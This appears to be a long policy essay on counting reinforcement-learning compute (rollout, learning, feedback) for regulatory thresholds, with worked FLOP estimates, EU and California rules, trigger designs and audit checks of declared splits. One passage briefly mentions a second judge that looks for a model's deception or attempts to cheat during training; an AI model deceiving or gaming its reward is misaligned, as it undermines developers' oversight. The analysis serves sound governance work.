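Software tests on ordinary processors are clearly feedback, but they add very little to a count of FLOP. If they replaced the judge in the example run and each attempt took five minutes to test, they would need 1.3 million processor-hours. Even if each processor performed 10^11 FLOP/s the whole time, the tests would add only 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1% of the run. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026), a paper on models that can fill in text in any order, excludes reward computation and code execution from its budget of 10^20 FLOP and says that the budget doesn't measure total training cost.

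A developer could report processor-hours next to the three categories instead of converting them into a misleadingly small number.

Tools that run on another company's AI models are harder to classify. In one set of tasks in *Divergent Paths*, an agent handles customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, and GPT-4o-mini plays the customer. GPT-4o-mini neither learns nor grades, but the agent can't finish its attempt without the customer's replies. Rollout is therefore the most sensible category for the compute used to generate those replies, even though the policy didn't write them. A simulated customer as large as the policy that read the whole conversation could roughly double rollout compute.

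The developer can't measure those operations because they run on OpenAI's chips. Partly for this reason, Casper and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for cost. When a developer buys access to an outside model, an auditor can check the bill even though the compute may be unknown. The cost threshold would also cover work by human graders, which can be expensive but uses no compute.

### The preference training of Tülu 3 405B

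An accounting rule can leave out two of the three categories even when the training process plainly includes them, as with Tülu 3 405B. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built this model by training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B further. One stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Erben and colleagues chose the model as a case study because Ai2 had published the details.

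A pool of outside models answers a set of prompts, and so does the reference model, which is Tülu after an earlier stage of training on example answers. GPT-4o grades the answers, and the developer uses the grades to pair better answers with worse ones, leaving many answers unpaired.

Next, the software runs both answers in each pair through the reference model and stores their log-probabilities, which measure how likely that model would have been to write them. During training, the software calculates the policy's log-probabilities for the same answers and compares them with the stored ones. The update then makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the reference model.

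Erben and colleagues count 8 FLOP per parameter per token for the update and the reference model's pass together. For 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens, this gives:

8 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^8) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

The count of 150 million tokens may be too low. The preference data for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model started from 271,000 prompts, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). If the larger model had as many pairs, the count would average only about 550 tokens per pair, including the prompt. But a tenfold error would hardly affect the total, because training the original Llama model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

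All of the 5 × 10^20 is learning under the formulas used here. The model wrote some of the answers and GPT-4o graded them, but Erben and colleagues exclude this rollout and feedback compute because other developers could reuse the answers and grades. They include the compute for the stored log-probabilities because those are useful only with this reference model.

The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the second question in their test, because Tülu's answers, much like AlphaGo Zero's games, depended on the model's state when it produced them. But the omitted rollout probably used a modest amount of compute. Writing 150 million tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about a quarter of what they counted, although discarded answers would add to this.

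The missing feedback compute could be much larger, but Ai2 had no way to measure it. Only OpenAI has the records for a hardware-based estimate, and its chips may process requests from many customers at once. For a parameter-based estimate, Ai2 could get the number of tokens from its bill, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's active parameter count. If the model had 200 billion active parameters instead of 20 billion, the same number of tokens would require ten times as many operations.

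The price of GPT-4o's grading gives a rough range for the compute it used. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* puts that price at about $10,000 for the smaller model, and Erben and colleagues cite about $7 million as the cost of 10^25 FLOP of training. At that rate, $10,000 would buy 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 30 times what they counted for the whole DPO stage. That is probably too high, because OpenAI's price includes profit and overheads, and generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. If the real figure were a hundredth as large, grading would take 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

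If the larger model's grading took about the same amount of compute, feedback accounted for between a fifth and nearly all of the compute used for grading and training combined. Even the highest estimate is less than 0.04% of the compute used to train Llama. Leaving out the grader therefore makes almost no difference to a threshold on total compute, but makes a threshold on feedback compute meaningless for this stage.

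Casper and colleagues would let the developer make an estimate based on market prices, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset that has no exact price, but would require the developer to document it. In a case like this one, reporting a range and attaching the bill would be more honest than reporting a precise figure or zero.

Developers can also make training pairs without grading. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* replaces GPT-4o and the pool of strong models with a small model and an even smaller one. Both answer each prompt, and the developer assumes that the larger model's answer is better. The paper reports strong gains from training on these pairs. Feedback compute really is zero here, although the update has the same form as before. A regulator who saw zero for both recipes couldn't tell which developer had used a powerful outside judge.

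### Tests that choose a checkpoint or the next tasks

Developers test a model repeatedly during training. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* tests its models after every 10^19 FLOP, or ten times in a full run, and leaves those tests out of its budget. Leaving them out is reasonable if people only read the results. The tests are harder to categorize when a developer uses the results to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) or decide what to train on next.

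Choosing a checkpoint usually takes little compute. If a developer tests 20 checkpoints from the example run on 10,000 problems, with four attempts at each, generating the answers takes 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 0.5% of the run's compute. The choice of test can still affect which model the developer releases. Wilhelm and Kao found that versions of their model with more compute spent on learning often scored higher on ordinary maths tests, while versions with a moderate amount scored higher when a judge graded the reasoning.

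Choosing tasks can take far more compute. For one task set in *Divergent Paths*, the researchers had a model try 400 tasks ten times each and kept the 200 that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. A developer who selected the example run's 1 million prompts the same way would have to test 2 million candidates, which would take 20 million extra attempts. Generating those attempts would take 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP and judging them 7.2 × 10^22. The total is 72% of the original run's compute, and a developer could report it under either evaluation or training.

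*Thomson* used a less direct version of the same process. Its developers adjusted the mixture of training data with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses earlier results to choose what to try next. Wilhelm and Kao also suggest using small pilot runs to find a good division of compute before starting a larger run. Each pilot run contains its own rollout, learning and feedback, even if the developer discards the resulting model.

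Tests used to select training tasks should count as rollout and feedback, because their scores determine what enters the updates. Tests used to choose between finished checkpoints can stay under evaluation, since they don't affect any parameters, but the developer should disclose that it used them for this. Pilot runs fit neither description well. A developer could list them separately with its abandoned experiments, and the counting rule would then determine whether they belong in the total.

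### User conversations that become training data

No current rule counts the ordinary use of a released model towards a training threshold. But the developer may later train a new version on some of the model's conversations with users, perhaps using ratings or follow-up questions to identify good answers. In that case, the model's earlier answers resemble rollouts, and the users' reactions resemble feedback that took no compute.

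If the example run's policy went into a popular product and processed 10^12 tokens a day, it would use 10^23 FLOP a day, almost as much as the entire example run. Counting all of this compute would reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in 100 days. If the developer trained on one conversation in 1,000, counting only those conversations would add 10^20 FLOP a day.

The developer would have answered its customers anyway, which is a reason to leave the traffic out of the count. This distinguishes the traffic from the rejected answers in rejection sampling, which exist only because someone wanted training data. The rule for those answers would otherwise seem to require counting all of the traffic, since the developer searched every conversation to find the useful ones. Recital 111 also supports leaving the traffic out, because it refers to activities meant to improve a model before deployment.

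The most useful test here is therefore the purpose of the compute. Generating the original answers doesn't count toward the total, but sorting, grading and training on them does. If a chatbot shows a user two answers and asks which is better, the second counts as rollout, because the user needed only one and the extra answer was generated for training. If a product did this for 1% of its answers, with both answers the same length, generating the extra text would take up to 1% of the compute used to serve customers, or as much as 10^21 FLOP a day in this example.

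### Choosing a convention

A developer can classify a computation as rollout, learning or feedback by its purpose, by the machine that ran it, or by where its output went. These three methods often give different results.

| Computation | By purpose | By machine | By data flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy grades its answer in the same text | Feedback | Rollout | Feedback, if the grade is used as a score |
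| Teacher scores the student's tokens | Feedback | Depends on which chips run the teacher | Feedback |
| Outside model plays a customer | Rollout | Not counted | Rollout |
| Tests select training tasks | Depends on the developer's stated aim | Usually rollout | Rollout and feedback |
| User conversations used for training | Not counted | Not counted | Rollout, once selected |

Assigning compute by purpose follows the ordinary meaning of the categories and handles user conversations well, but an inspector has to rely on the developer's account of what it intended. Casper and colleagues' exemption for safety work has the same problem. Even if auditors checked each justification, a developer close to a limit would have a reason to describe its purposes selectively.

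When each job has its own chips, assigning compute by machine is the easiest method to check. In a later reinforcement-learning stage for Tülu 3 405B, 16 chips generated attempts and 240 trained the policy, according to Ai2's *tulu 3 405B*. Each round of generation took about 550 seconds. If each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, the 16 generation chips could have done at most 8.8 × 10^18 FLOP of rollout per round, regardless of the software they ran.

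This method fails when jobs share chips or use an outside service. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer could put tracked and untracked work on separate hardware, but sending data between the two might slow the training. Training software may not measure every job either. VERL, a widely used reinforcement-learning library, reports utilisation only for updates to the policy. *Planner-R1* (2025), a paper on training agents, calculates its compute from those reports and so leaves out generation and the reference model. By Shen and colleagues' formula, those two jobs would account for 40% of the total.

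Assigning compute by data flow settles most of the cases in this section because it depends on what happened to an output, which software can record. However, it requires a detailed map of the training process. Erben and colleagues list data-flow diagrams among the documents that a parameter-based estimate may require, and companies may consider these confidential. The method also needs an extra rule for outputs that no later step uses, such as discarded attempts.

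Data flow is the best default, with machine records as a check and purpose for the few cases that remain. A developer could apply it in this order:

1. Find out whether the output affected an update or the choice of training tasks. If it did neither, record the computation as evaluation or ordinary use.
2. Count attempts as rollout, along with any outside model's replies that the policy needed to continue. Count scores as feedback and the policy's updates as learning. List text that another model wrote in advance as data.
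3. Add rejected attempts and answers to the same category as the ones kept, unless the developer would have generated them anyway to serve users.
4. Give reference-model passes and judge training their own lines, so that a regulator can move them.
5. If one text contains both an attempt and a grade and the software can't separate them, count all of it as rollout and disclose the self-grading.
6. For work on another company's hardware, report the number of tokens, the bill and an estimated range.
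7. Compare the sum with the chip records, and explain any large gap.

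## Setting a trigger on feedback or evaluation spending

A legislator who wanted a trigger on feedback compute would have to choose what to measure, what level activates the trigger, and what duty follows. The measure could be the absolute amount of feedback compute, its share of a larger total, or its growth since the developer last assessed the model's safety. The duty could be to notify a regulator, test the model or pause training. No law in force appears to use feedback compute as a trigger. However, several rules and proposals apply to only part of a model's training or measure growth, and a feedback trigger would share many of their problems.

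### Amounts, shares and growth

An absolute level, such as 5 × 10^22 FLOP of feedback, is the simplest to state, but it goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that pace, a developer using a hundredth of the limit could reach it in ten months or less, though the pace can't last long because reasoning training would soon need every available chip. Casper and colleagues recommend reviewing compute thresholds every three to six months.

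A threshold set as a share of compute doesn't need raising every time budgets grow, but the law has to define the total. Feedback used 47% of the compute in the example run. If the developer had pre-trained the same policy on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, feedback would be less than 2% of all training compute, including pre-training.

A trigger based on feedback's share of compute also doesn't account for scale. Feedback took about 40% of the compute in Wilhelm and Kao's runs with a reward model, which were millions of times smaller than the example run. The rough estimates for Xiaomi's trillion-parameter model were 7–10%. A trigger at 25% would therefore apply to a small university experiment but not to one of the largest openly documented reinforcement-learning runs. Adding a minimum amount of compute would exempt the university experiment, but the trigger still wouldn't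 apply to Xiaomi's run.

Growth is a natural measure for safety testing, because an assessment becomes less reliable as the model changes. But a developer that switches from using programs to check answers to using a tiny judge model would show enormous growth in feedback compute, because it started from almost nothing. The rule would again need a minimum amount. It would also have to measure growth since the last assessment, or a developer could make many small increases without ever reaching the required multiple.

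The choice of what to measure matters more for growth than for the other two. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. If so, a rule triggered by growth in total training compute since an assessment of GPT-4.5 would not have required OpenAI to assess GPT-5, but a rule triggered by growth in post-training compute might well have.

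### Notify, test or pause

The duty should be milder when the measure that triggers it is a weaker indicator of danger. An unnecessary notification takes some staff time, but an unnecessary pause can leave thousands of chips idle.

The EU's procedure is a useful model for a mild duty. According to the European Commission, developers should estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. They report the amount to two significant figures and explain their method. A developer can argue that its model is not among the most capable despite the compute, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

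A developer would find feedback compute harder to predict than pre-training compute. The developer chooses the amount of pre-training text in advance, but feedback compute depends on how long the policy's attempts are, how many the software drops before scoring, and how much the judge writes. A notification rule could therefore have developers submit an early estimate and correct it if it proves wrong.

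Timing is a bigger problem for testing and pausing. If every attempt in the example run takes the same compute, feedback compute passes 5 × 10^22 FLOP after 87% of the attempts, so a pause would come when the model was nearly finished. If the same limit applied to rollout, learning and feedback together, the run would cross it after 41% of them, leaving more time to test the model and change the remaining training.

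### Triggers on part of a model's training

The clearest precedent for a separate limit is a treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The table of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* also lists a ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

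A separate cap on post-training makes sense when powerful models already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A treaty can't undo that training, but a post-training cap could limit how much further anyone improves such models.

With the large judge, the example run uses 1.22 × 10^23 FLOP and exceeds the cap. If the definition of post-training left out the judge's work, the same run would count as 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP and stay below the cap. The treaty's negotiators would therefore have to decide whether feedback counts as post-training, even though the cap doesn't mention feedback.

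Another proposal in the same table would require a licence, with no numerical threshold, for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however little compute they use. This criterion is closer to what regulators care about, but a developer has to measure or predict the increase before it knows whether it needs a licence.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate trigger for fine-tuning. It would have covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered one with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million. Training the original model had to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a smaller model with the same amount of compute would not have met this test.

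President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models but 10^23 for models that used biological sequence data. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warned that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by limiting the amount of biological data. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in how thresholds are set. But the same tactic would work on a feedback threshold, because a developer can change which category its computation falls into.

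#### Fine-tuning above 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a relative trigger for the executive order in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), written while the order was still in force. Fine-tuning would count towards the 10^26 threshold only if it took more than 15% of the original training compute, in one run or several combined. They wanted to exclude routine fine-tuning, which usually took less than 1%, and include retraining that a developer had presented as fine-tuning.

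They derived the 15% from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how compute reduces a language model's loss, or its error in predicting text. They put the random variation in loss at about 1%, so they looked for a 2% fall, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, the required increase is:

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up. The calculation may contain a mistake. In Chinchilla's fitted formula, extra compute reduces only the part of the loss above a fixed floor, and the exponent appears to apply only to that part. The floor makes up most of a large model's loss, so cutting the total loss by 2% would take far more than 14.4% extra compute.

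Even a correct figure would be weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because it comes from further training on ordinary text. Some of their other evidence suggests that 15% is too high. They plot three families of fine-tuned models that used less than 10% of the original compute, and some improved considerably on particular tests. They also mention a method that greatly improved performance with 0.1–1%. If Epoch AI's guess is right that o1's extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, the 15% rule would not have covered that training.

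The rule also creates a sudden jump. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If it fine-tunes the model with another 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 14.4% of the pre-training compute, the official total stays at 9 × 10^25 although the real total is above 10^26. With 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer passes 15%, all the fine-tuning counts, and the model crosses the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest also requiring developers to report when they pass 15%, but a developer who stopped just short would still report nothing.

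#### The EU's one-third test

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission prefers a relative level because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number of FLOP would therefore be stricter on people who modify large models than on those who make the same change to small ones.

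If the company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is in the class with systemic risk, or 3.3 × 10^22 if it is an ordinary general-purpose model. For an ordinary model, the European Commission asks the new provider to document only its own changes and training data. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model this heavily has to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

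This may be the closest rule in force to a trigger on a single category. For an ordinary model, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, which could arguably mean learning compute alone. Suppose a company did the example run on such a model and the 3.3 × 10^22 threshold applied. Its learning compute of 5.12 × 10^22 would make it the provider. If it discarded half the attempts after scoring them, its learning compute would fall to 2.56 × 10^22 and it would avoid the provider's duties, although the whole run would still use 9.6 × 10^22.

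When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to pass the test, which it calls forward-looking. The test applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. If the original developer keeps training its own model, the Commission adds the new compute to the model's existing total.

### Effective compute

Some developers' safety frameworks have used growth triggers based on *effective compute*, an estimate of how much compute older methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. If a better method halves the compute needed for a given result, a run of 10^25 FLOP with that method counts as 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

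In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI used a twofold increase in the first version of its Preparedness Framework the same year. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. These multiples show how to write a growth trigger, but they aren't a reliable guide to the companies' current commitments because all three have since rewritten these documents.

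Testing every three months would matter more for reinforcement learning than the compute multiples. In raw compute, o1's extra training fell far short of even OpenAI's threshold of a doubling. Effective compute, which measures training by its results, was meant to solve this problem but may not. Epoch AI believes that the same amount of further pre-training would have barely improved GPT-4o's scores. If so, matching o1's gains through pre-training could take an enormous amount of compute or be impossible.

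An early draft of SB 1047 came close to putting effective compute into law. It covered any model trained with enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect it to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024 on common benchmarks. The legislature replaced this test with the fixed numbers in the final bill.

Distillation shows how uncertain such a conversion can be. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, and they recommend that regulators allow for savings of up to about tenfold. A student model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 5 × 10^25 if regulators assumed a 60% saving, and as 2 × 10^26 if they assumed a tenfold one. A threshold of 10^26 would cover the model only under the tenfold assumption.

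A developer could also skip the conversion to effective compute and use the model's test results or loss directly to decide whether more thorough testing is necessary. It needs one of those measurements to estimate effective compute anyway. Effective compute has an advantage mainly before training, when the developer can predict the result but has no model to test.

### Three rules applied to the example run

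The earlier versions of the example run show how different triggers would work. The first rule below applies when feedback exceeds 5 × 10^22 FLOP, the second when feedback exceeds 25% of the run's compute, and the third when rollout, learning and feedback together exceed 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Amounts are in units of 10^22 FLOP.

| Version | Feedback | All three | Feedback above 5 | Feedback above 25% | All three above 5 |
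|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 5.76 (47%) | 12.16 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program tests replace the judge | near 0 | 6.40 | No | No | Yes |
| Second copy of the policy grades | 1.44 (18%) | 7.84 | No | No | Yes |
| Half the attempts dropped after scoring | 5.76 (60%) | 9.60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Half the attempts dropped before scoring | 2.88 (43%) | 6.72 | No | Yes | Yes |

Both feedback rules apply only to versions with the large judge, and the absolute rule doesn't cover the one in which that judge reads half as many attempts. The combined rule applies to all five versions.

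A developer could avoid the first rule by using a slightly smaller judge, which might grade almost as well. Reducing the judge from 200 billion to 170 billion parameters lowers feedback compute to 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the limit.

To avoid the 25% rule this way, the developer would need a much smaller judge, with about 74 billion parameters. It could instead keep the large judge and add 28 million attempts scored by programs. Total compute would rise to more than 23 × 10^22, and feedback's share would fall to just below 25%. The developer could therefore escape extra duties by training its model almost three times as much, even though a safety rule should reward the opposite.

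The combined rule is harder to avoid. Even without a judge, the developer would have to cut the number of attempts by more than a fifth to get below the limit. Relabeling compute within the run doesn't change the combined total. In the earlier example of a teacher model, classifying its scoring as learning instead of feedback reduced the feedback share from 50% to zero, but the total stayed at 10.24 × 10^22 FLOP. Even if a regulator classified the teacher's work as data and excluded it, the remaining 5.12 × 10^22 FLOP would slightly exceed the limit.

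Some boundaries still matter under a combined rule. A developer could move compute outside reinforcement learning by generating and filtering answers before the run and calling them synthetic data. A rule on all training compute would close this gap if it also counted the compute used to produce that data.

A coarse category can't distinguish between kinds of training. The combined rule, for example, treats a run scored by simple programs the same as a run scored by a powerful judge, which loses important information if the judge matters for safety. Dividing the compute more finely would preserve that information, but it would also give developers more ways to change the result without changing the training much. A finer trigger is worthwhile only if the category it isolates is a better indicator of danger than the combined amount.

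### Feedback hidden by reporting allowances

A trigger on feedback would fail if developers could legally leave the feedback out of their reports. The allowances described earlier are large enough to permit this. Erben and colleagues would let developers omit almost 20% of total compute, and the Frontier Model Forum would let them omit almost 5% if they applied its allowance to a whole stage of training.

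For a model with a total of 10^25 FLOP, a 20% allowance is 2 × 10^24, or 40 times the 5 × 10^22 limit on feedback, and a 5% allowance is 5 × 10^23, or ten times the limit. The example run's feedback would be less than 0.6% of that total, so a developer could leave out all of it and remain well within either allowance. A 5% allowance already equals the limit at a total of 10^24 FLOP, and a 20% allowance does at 2.5 × 10^23.

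A law could apply the allowance to each category separately. Understating the example run's feedback by 5% would remove about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, too little to bring it below the limit. Understating it by 20% would remove 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, lowering the reported amount to 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the limit. A developer near the limit would therefore need better records for its judge than current rules require for the whole model.

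Reporting rules for model variants can also hide feedback compute. Developers often make several versions of one pre-trained model. If several exceed a compute threshold, the Frontier Model Forum would require a report on only the best one in each period, such as every six months. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^22 FLOP of feedback on each of four versions. The total is 8 × 10^22, but no single version reaches 5 × 10^22, and a regulator might receive figures for only one. The European Commission treats a developer's later work on a pre-trained model as part of the same model's lifecycle, which is a better starting point for adding up feedback across versions. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether parallel versions share one total.

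### Limits and minimums on evaluation compute

A trigger on evaluation compute, meaning compute used for tests whose results don't steer training, would penalize careful developers. Suppose a law imposed extra duties on anyone who used more than 10^22 FLOP to test a model for dangerous abilities. Running the example policy 100 times on each of 10,000 tasks takes 8 × 10^20 FLOP, and grading those attempts with the 200-billion-parameter judge takes another 3.6 × 10^21. The developer could test two versions of the model this thoroughly, but testing a third would exceed the limit.

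A developer could stay under the trigger by making fewer test attempts, which would make rare failures harder to find. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, 30,000 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it, while 1,000 attempts give a chance of under 10%. Casper and colleagues would exempt tests done only to reduce risks to society, because counting them would give developers a reason to test less.

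Requiring a minimum amount of evaluation would reverse that incentive, but it would reward developers for using compute regardless of the tests' quality. If the minimum were 1% of the example run, the developer could meet it by having the policy answer an easy quiz about 1.5 million times at the usual length. It could also use a larger judge than necessary or ask for longer answers. By contrast, generating the 30,000 attempts needed to look for the rare failure takes only 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.02% of the run.

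A minimum for evaluation compute can penalise better methods. If the developer in the earlier example replaced its judge with a reliable checking program, evaluation compute would fall from 4.4 × 10^21 to 8 × 10^20 FLOP with no loss of quality. Human experts may spend weeks trying to get a model to help with a weapon, but this uses very little compute because most of the cost is their time. A minimum based on money would count their work, but the developer could meet it by overpaying.

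A regulator may still reasonably worry that a company in a hurry will give its safety testers too few chips. Requiring a number of attempts, a range of tasks, or evidence that the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities would address this better than a minimum on spending. The AI Act is closer to this approach, since it requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and to include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

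Test results could also serve as a trigger. Cohere suggests looking more closely at models that score in the top percentiles on regularly updated benchmarks. This would include an unusually capable small model that a compute threshold misses. Developers might train their models to score lower on those benchmarks, so the regulator would need some tests that developers hadn't seen.

### Is there a good case for a feedback trigger?

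The best argument for this trigger is that a rise in feedback compute could be an early sign of new abilities. Epoch AI says that feedback quality directly determines how effective reinforcement learning is and what abilities the model gains. A sudden rise in judge compute might therefore mean that a developer had begun training on tasks that were previously too difficult to score.

Such a warning could come before the abilities appeared in a finished product. It could also reveal a change that total compute would hide, since a large increase in feedback compute may be tiny compared with the compute used for pre-training. Caputo recommends that regulators monitor inputs such as data and the compute used to run models, in case the scale of pre-training becomes less informative. Feedback compute would fit that approach because most of it is used to run judge models.

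However, the argument is about the quality of feedback, and a trigger would measure its quantity. A small judge with good instructions may grade better than a large judge with poor ones. Some of the best feedback takes almost no compute, as when a program checks a mathematical proof. The results from Wilhelm and Kao and from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described earlier, also support this point.

Neither Epoch AI nor Wilhelm and Kao show that feedback compute predicts capability across models, and the link to risk is even less certain. Epoch AI says researchers poorly understand how the different uses of compute contribute to capability or interact. A judge's value may depend on how good the policy already is, so the same amount of feedback could have a large effect on one model and almost none on another.

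A useful experiment would be to train copies of one policy on the same tasks, with the same rollout and learning compute, and vary only the judge's compute. Researchers could then test whether more feedback compute led to higher scores on new tasks, including tests of dangerous abilities. They would have to repeat the experiment with judges of different quality, since a larger judge might help simply because it was better. A regulator would also need to know whether any relationship held for large models trained by different companies.

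Feedback can also make a model safer. If the developer of the example run added a second judge, as large as the first, to look for deception or attempts to cheat, feedback compute would double to 11.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Under a feedback trigger, this developer would appear riskier than one that used a single judge and ignored cheating. Exempting the second judge would help, but the regulator would have to decide whether the judge improved only safety or also made the model more capable.

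For now, feedback compute is better used as a reported figure than as a trigger. A law could use total compute, or the combined compute for reinforcement learning, to decide who must notify the regulator. It could then require the notification to list rollout, learning and feedback compute separately. Developers would gain less by moving computation between categories, because their duties wouldn't depend on the split. If regulators also collected test results, they could find out whether feedback compute predicts anything they care about before attaching a stricter duty to it.

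## Checking a declared split

Suppose a developer reports the example run's three figures: 1.28 × 10^22 FLOP for rollout, 5.12 × 10^22 for learning and 5.76 × 10^22 for feedback. An auditor can't check them without the counts used to calculate them, because many other splits would add up to the same total. The auditor and the developer should also agree beforehand on how to classify borderline work, because otherwise an honest difference in convention could look like a false report.

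### Records to request

The table lists the records an auditor should ask for, with the example run's entries. The chip-hours and utilisation figures are the ones assumed earlier, for chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Record | Example run |
|---|---|
| Attempts started, scored and trained on | 16 million of each |
| Tokens the policy generated | 1.28 × 10^11 |
| Tokens the judge read and wrote | 1.28 × 10^11 and 0.16 × 10^11 |
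| Tokens trained on, and number of passes | 1.28 × 10^11, one pass |
| Active parameters | Policy 50 billion, judge 200 billion |
| Chip-hours for rollout, learning and feedback | 71,000, 41,000 and 77,000 |
| Average utilisation for each | 5%, 35% and 21% |
| Bills for outside judge services | None |

Erben and colleagues recommend similar records, broken down by training phase, for checking a compute total. They also want developers to write out the formula for each phase and link its numbers to the supporting documents. Checking a split requires more detail, because a single reinforcement learning phase contains rollout, learning and feedback compute.

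A more detailed report doesn't need a log from every chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and Erben and colleagues would let developers submit averages instead of per-chip logs. For a split, the developer could submit an average for each group of chips that did a single job, plus the switching log for any chips that did several.

### Reconciling the records

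The policy can't train on more of its own tokens than it generated, unless the software uses some attempts more than once. Prompts and tool outputs also pass through the model during training, so the auditor should leave them out of this comparison. If the policy generated 0.64 × 10^11 tokens and trained on 1.28 × 10^11, the developer may have used every attempt twice. Otherwise, half the attempts came from somewhere else, and the rollout figure may be missing the compute used to generate them.

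The number of scores should also match the number of attempts. Under GRPO, every attempt in an update needs a score, so 16 million attempts require 16 million scores. If the judge's log has only 10 million, a checking program or an outside service must have produced the other 6 million. The auditor should count scores instead of calls to the judge, because a judge may compare all 16 attempts at a problem in one call.

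The auditor can then divide the declared FLOP by the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and separately by the FLOP the chips could have performed at peak speed. If the developer reports half the judge's work as learning to stay below a limit of 5 × 10^22 FLOP on feedback, the total stays at 12.16 × 10^22 FLOP.

| | Accurate split | False split |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 5.12 × 10^22 | 8.00 × 10^22 |
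| Implied utilisation for learning | 35% | 54% |
| FLOP per parameter per token trained on | 8 | 12.5 |
| Feedback | 5.76 × 10^22 | 2.88 × 10^22 |
| Implied utilisation for feedback | 21% | 10% |
| FLOP per parameter per token judged | 2 | 1 |

The chip-hours alone wouldn't expose this. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the usual utilisation range for training language models, so 54% is high but possible. For a judge that is often idle, 10% is believable. Separate utilisation measurements for each job would help, if the developer hadn't altered them too.

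The discrepancies with the token counts are harder to explain. The judge uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it processes, so a figure of 1 means that it processed only half the recorded tokens or was half its stated size. The learning figure of 12.5 is also too high for one training pass, which takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token when a reference model is included.

The developer could change the token counts to fit the declared split. But the tokens trained on would then exceed the tokens generated by 56%, and the developer would have to claim to have reused more than half the attempts. The auditor could ask for the list of attempts in each update, which would show whether any appeared twice.

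### Rerunning a sample of the training

A developer could still invent a full set of consistent records. To guard against this, the auditor could choose some training steps at random and have the developer repeat them under supervision. The developer would have to save or reconstruct the policy's parameters, the prompts and the attempts for those steps. New attempts may differ from the originals, so the auditor can instead run the saved attempts through the judge and the update, and count the operations directly.

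Suppose the example run had 1,000 steps and the developer had falsified the records for a tenth of them. If the auditor checked 29 steps at random, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one with a false record. Repeating those 29 steps would take up to 2.9% of the original compute, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The auditor would need a larger sample to find rarer falsifications, and couldn't find steps that the developer left out of the records by rerunning the recorded ones.

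*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposed international agreements. Three include rerunning declared work, and four include a cryptographic proof of training, which would let a developer show that a declared run took place without revealing its details. To verify a declared split, such a proof would have to cover generation and judging as well as the updates.

### Comparing two estimates of the total

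Erben and colleagues propose that developers estimate total compute twice, once from chip records and once from parameters and tokens. The two estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68, across 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had published enough information for both methods.

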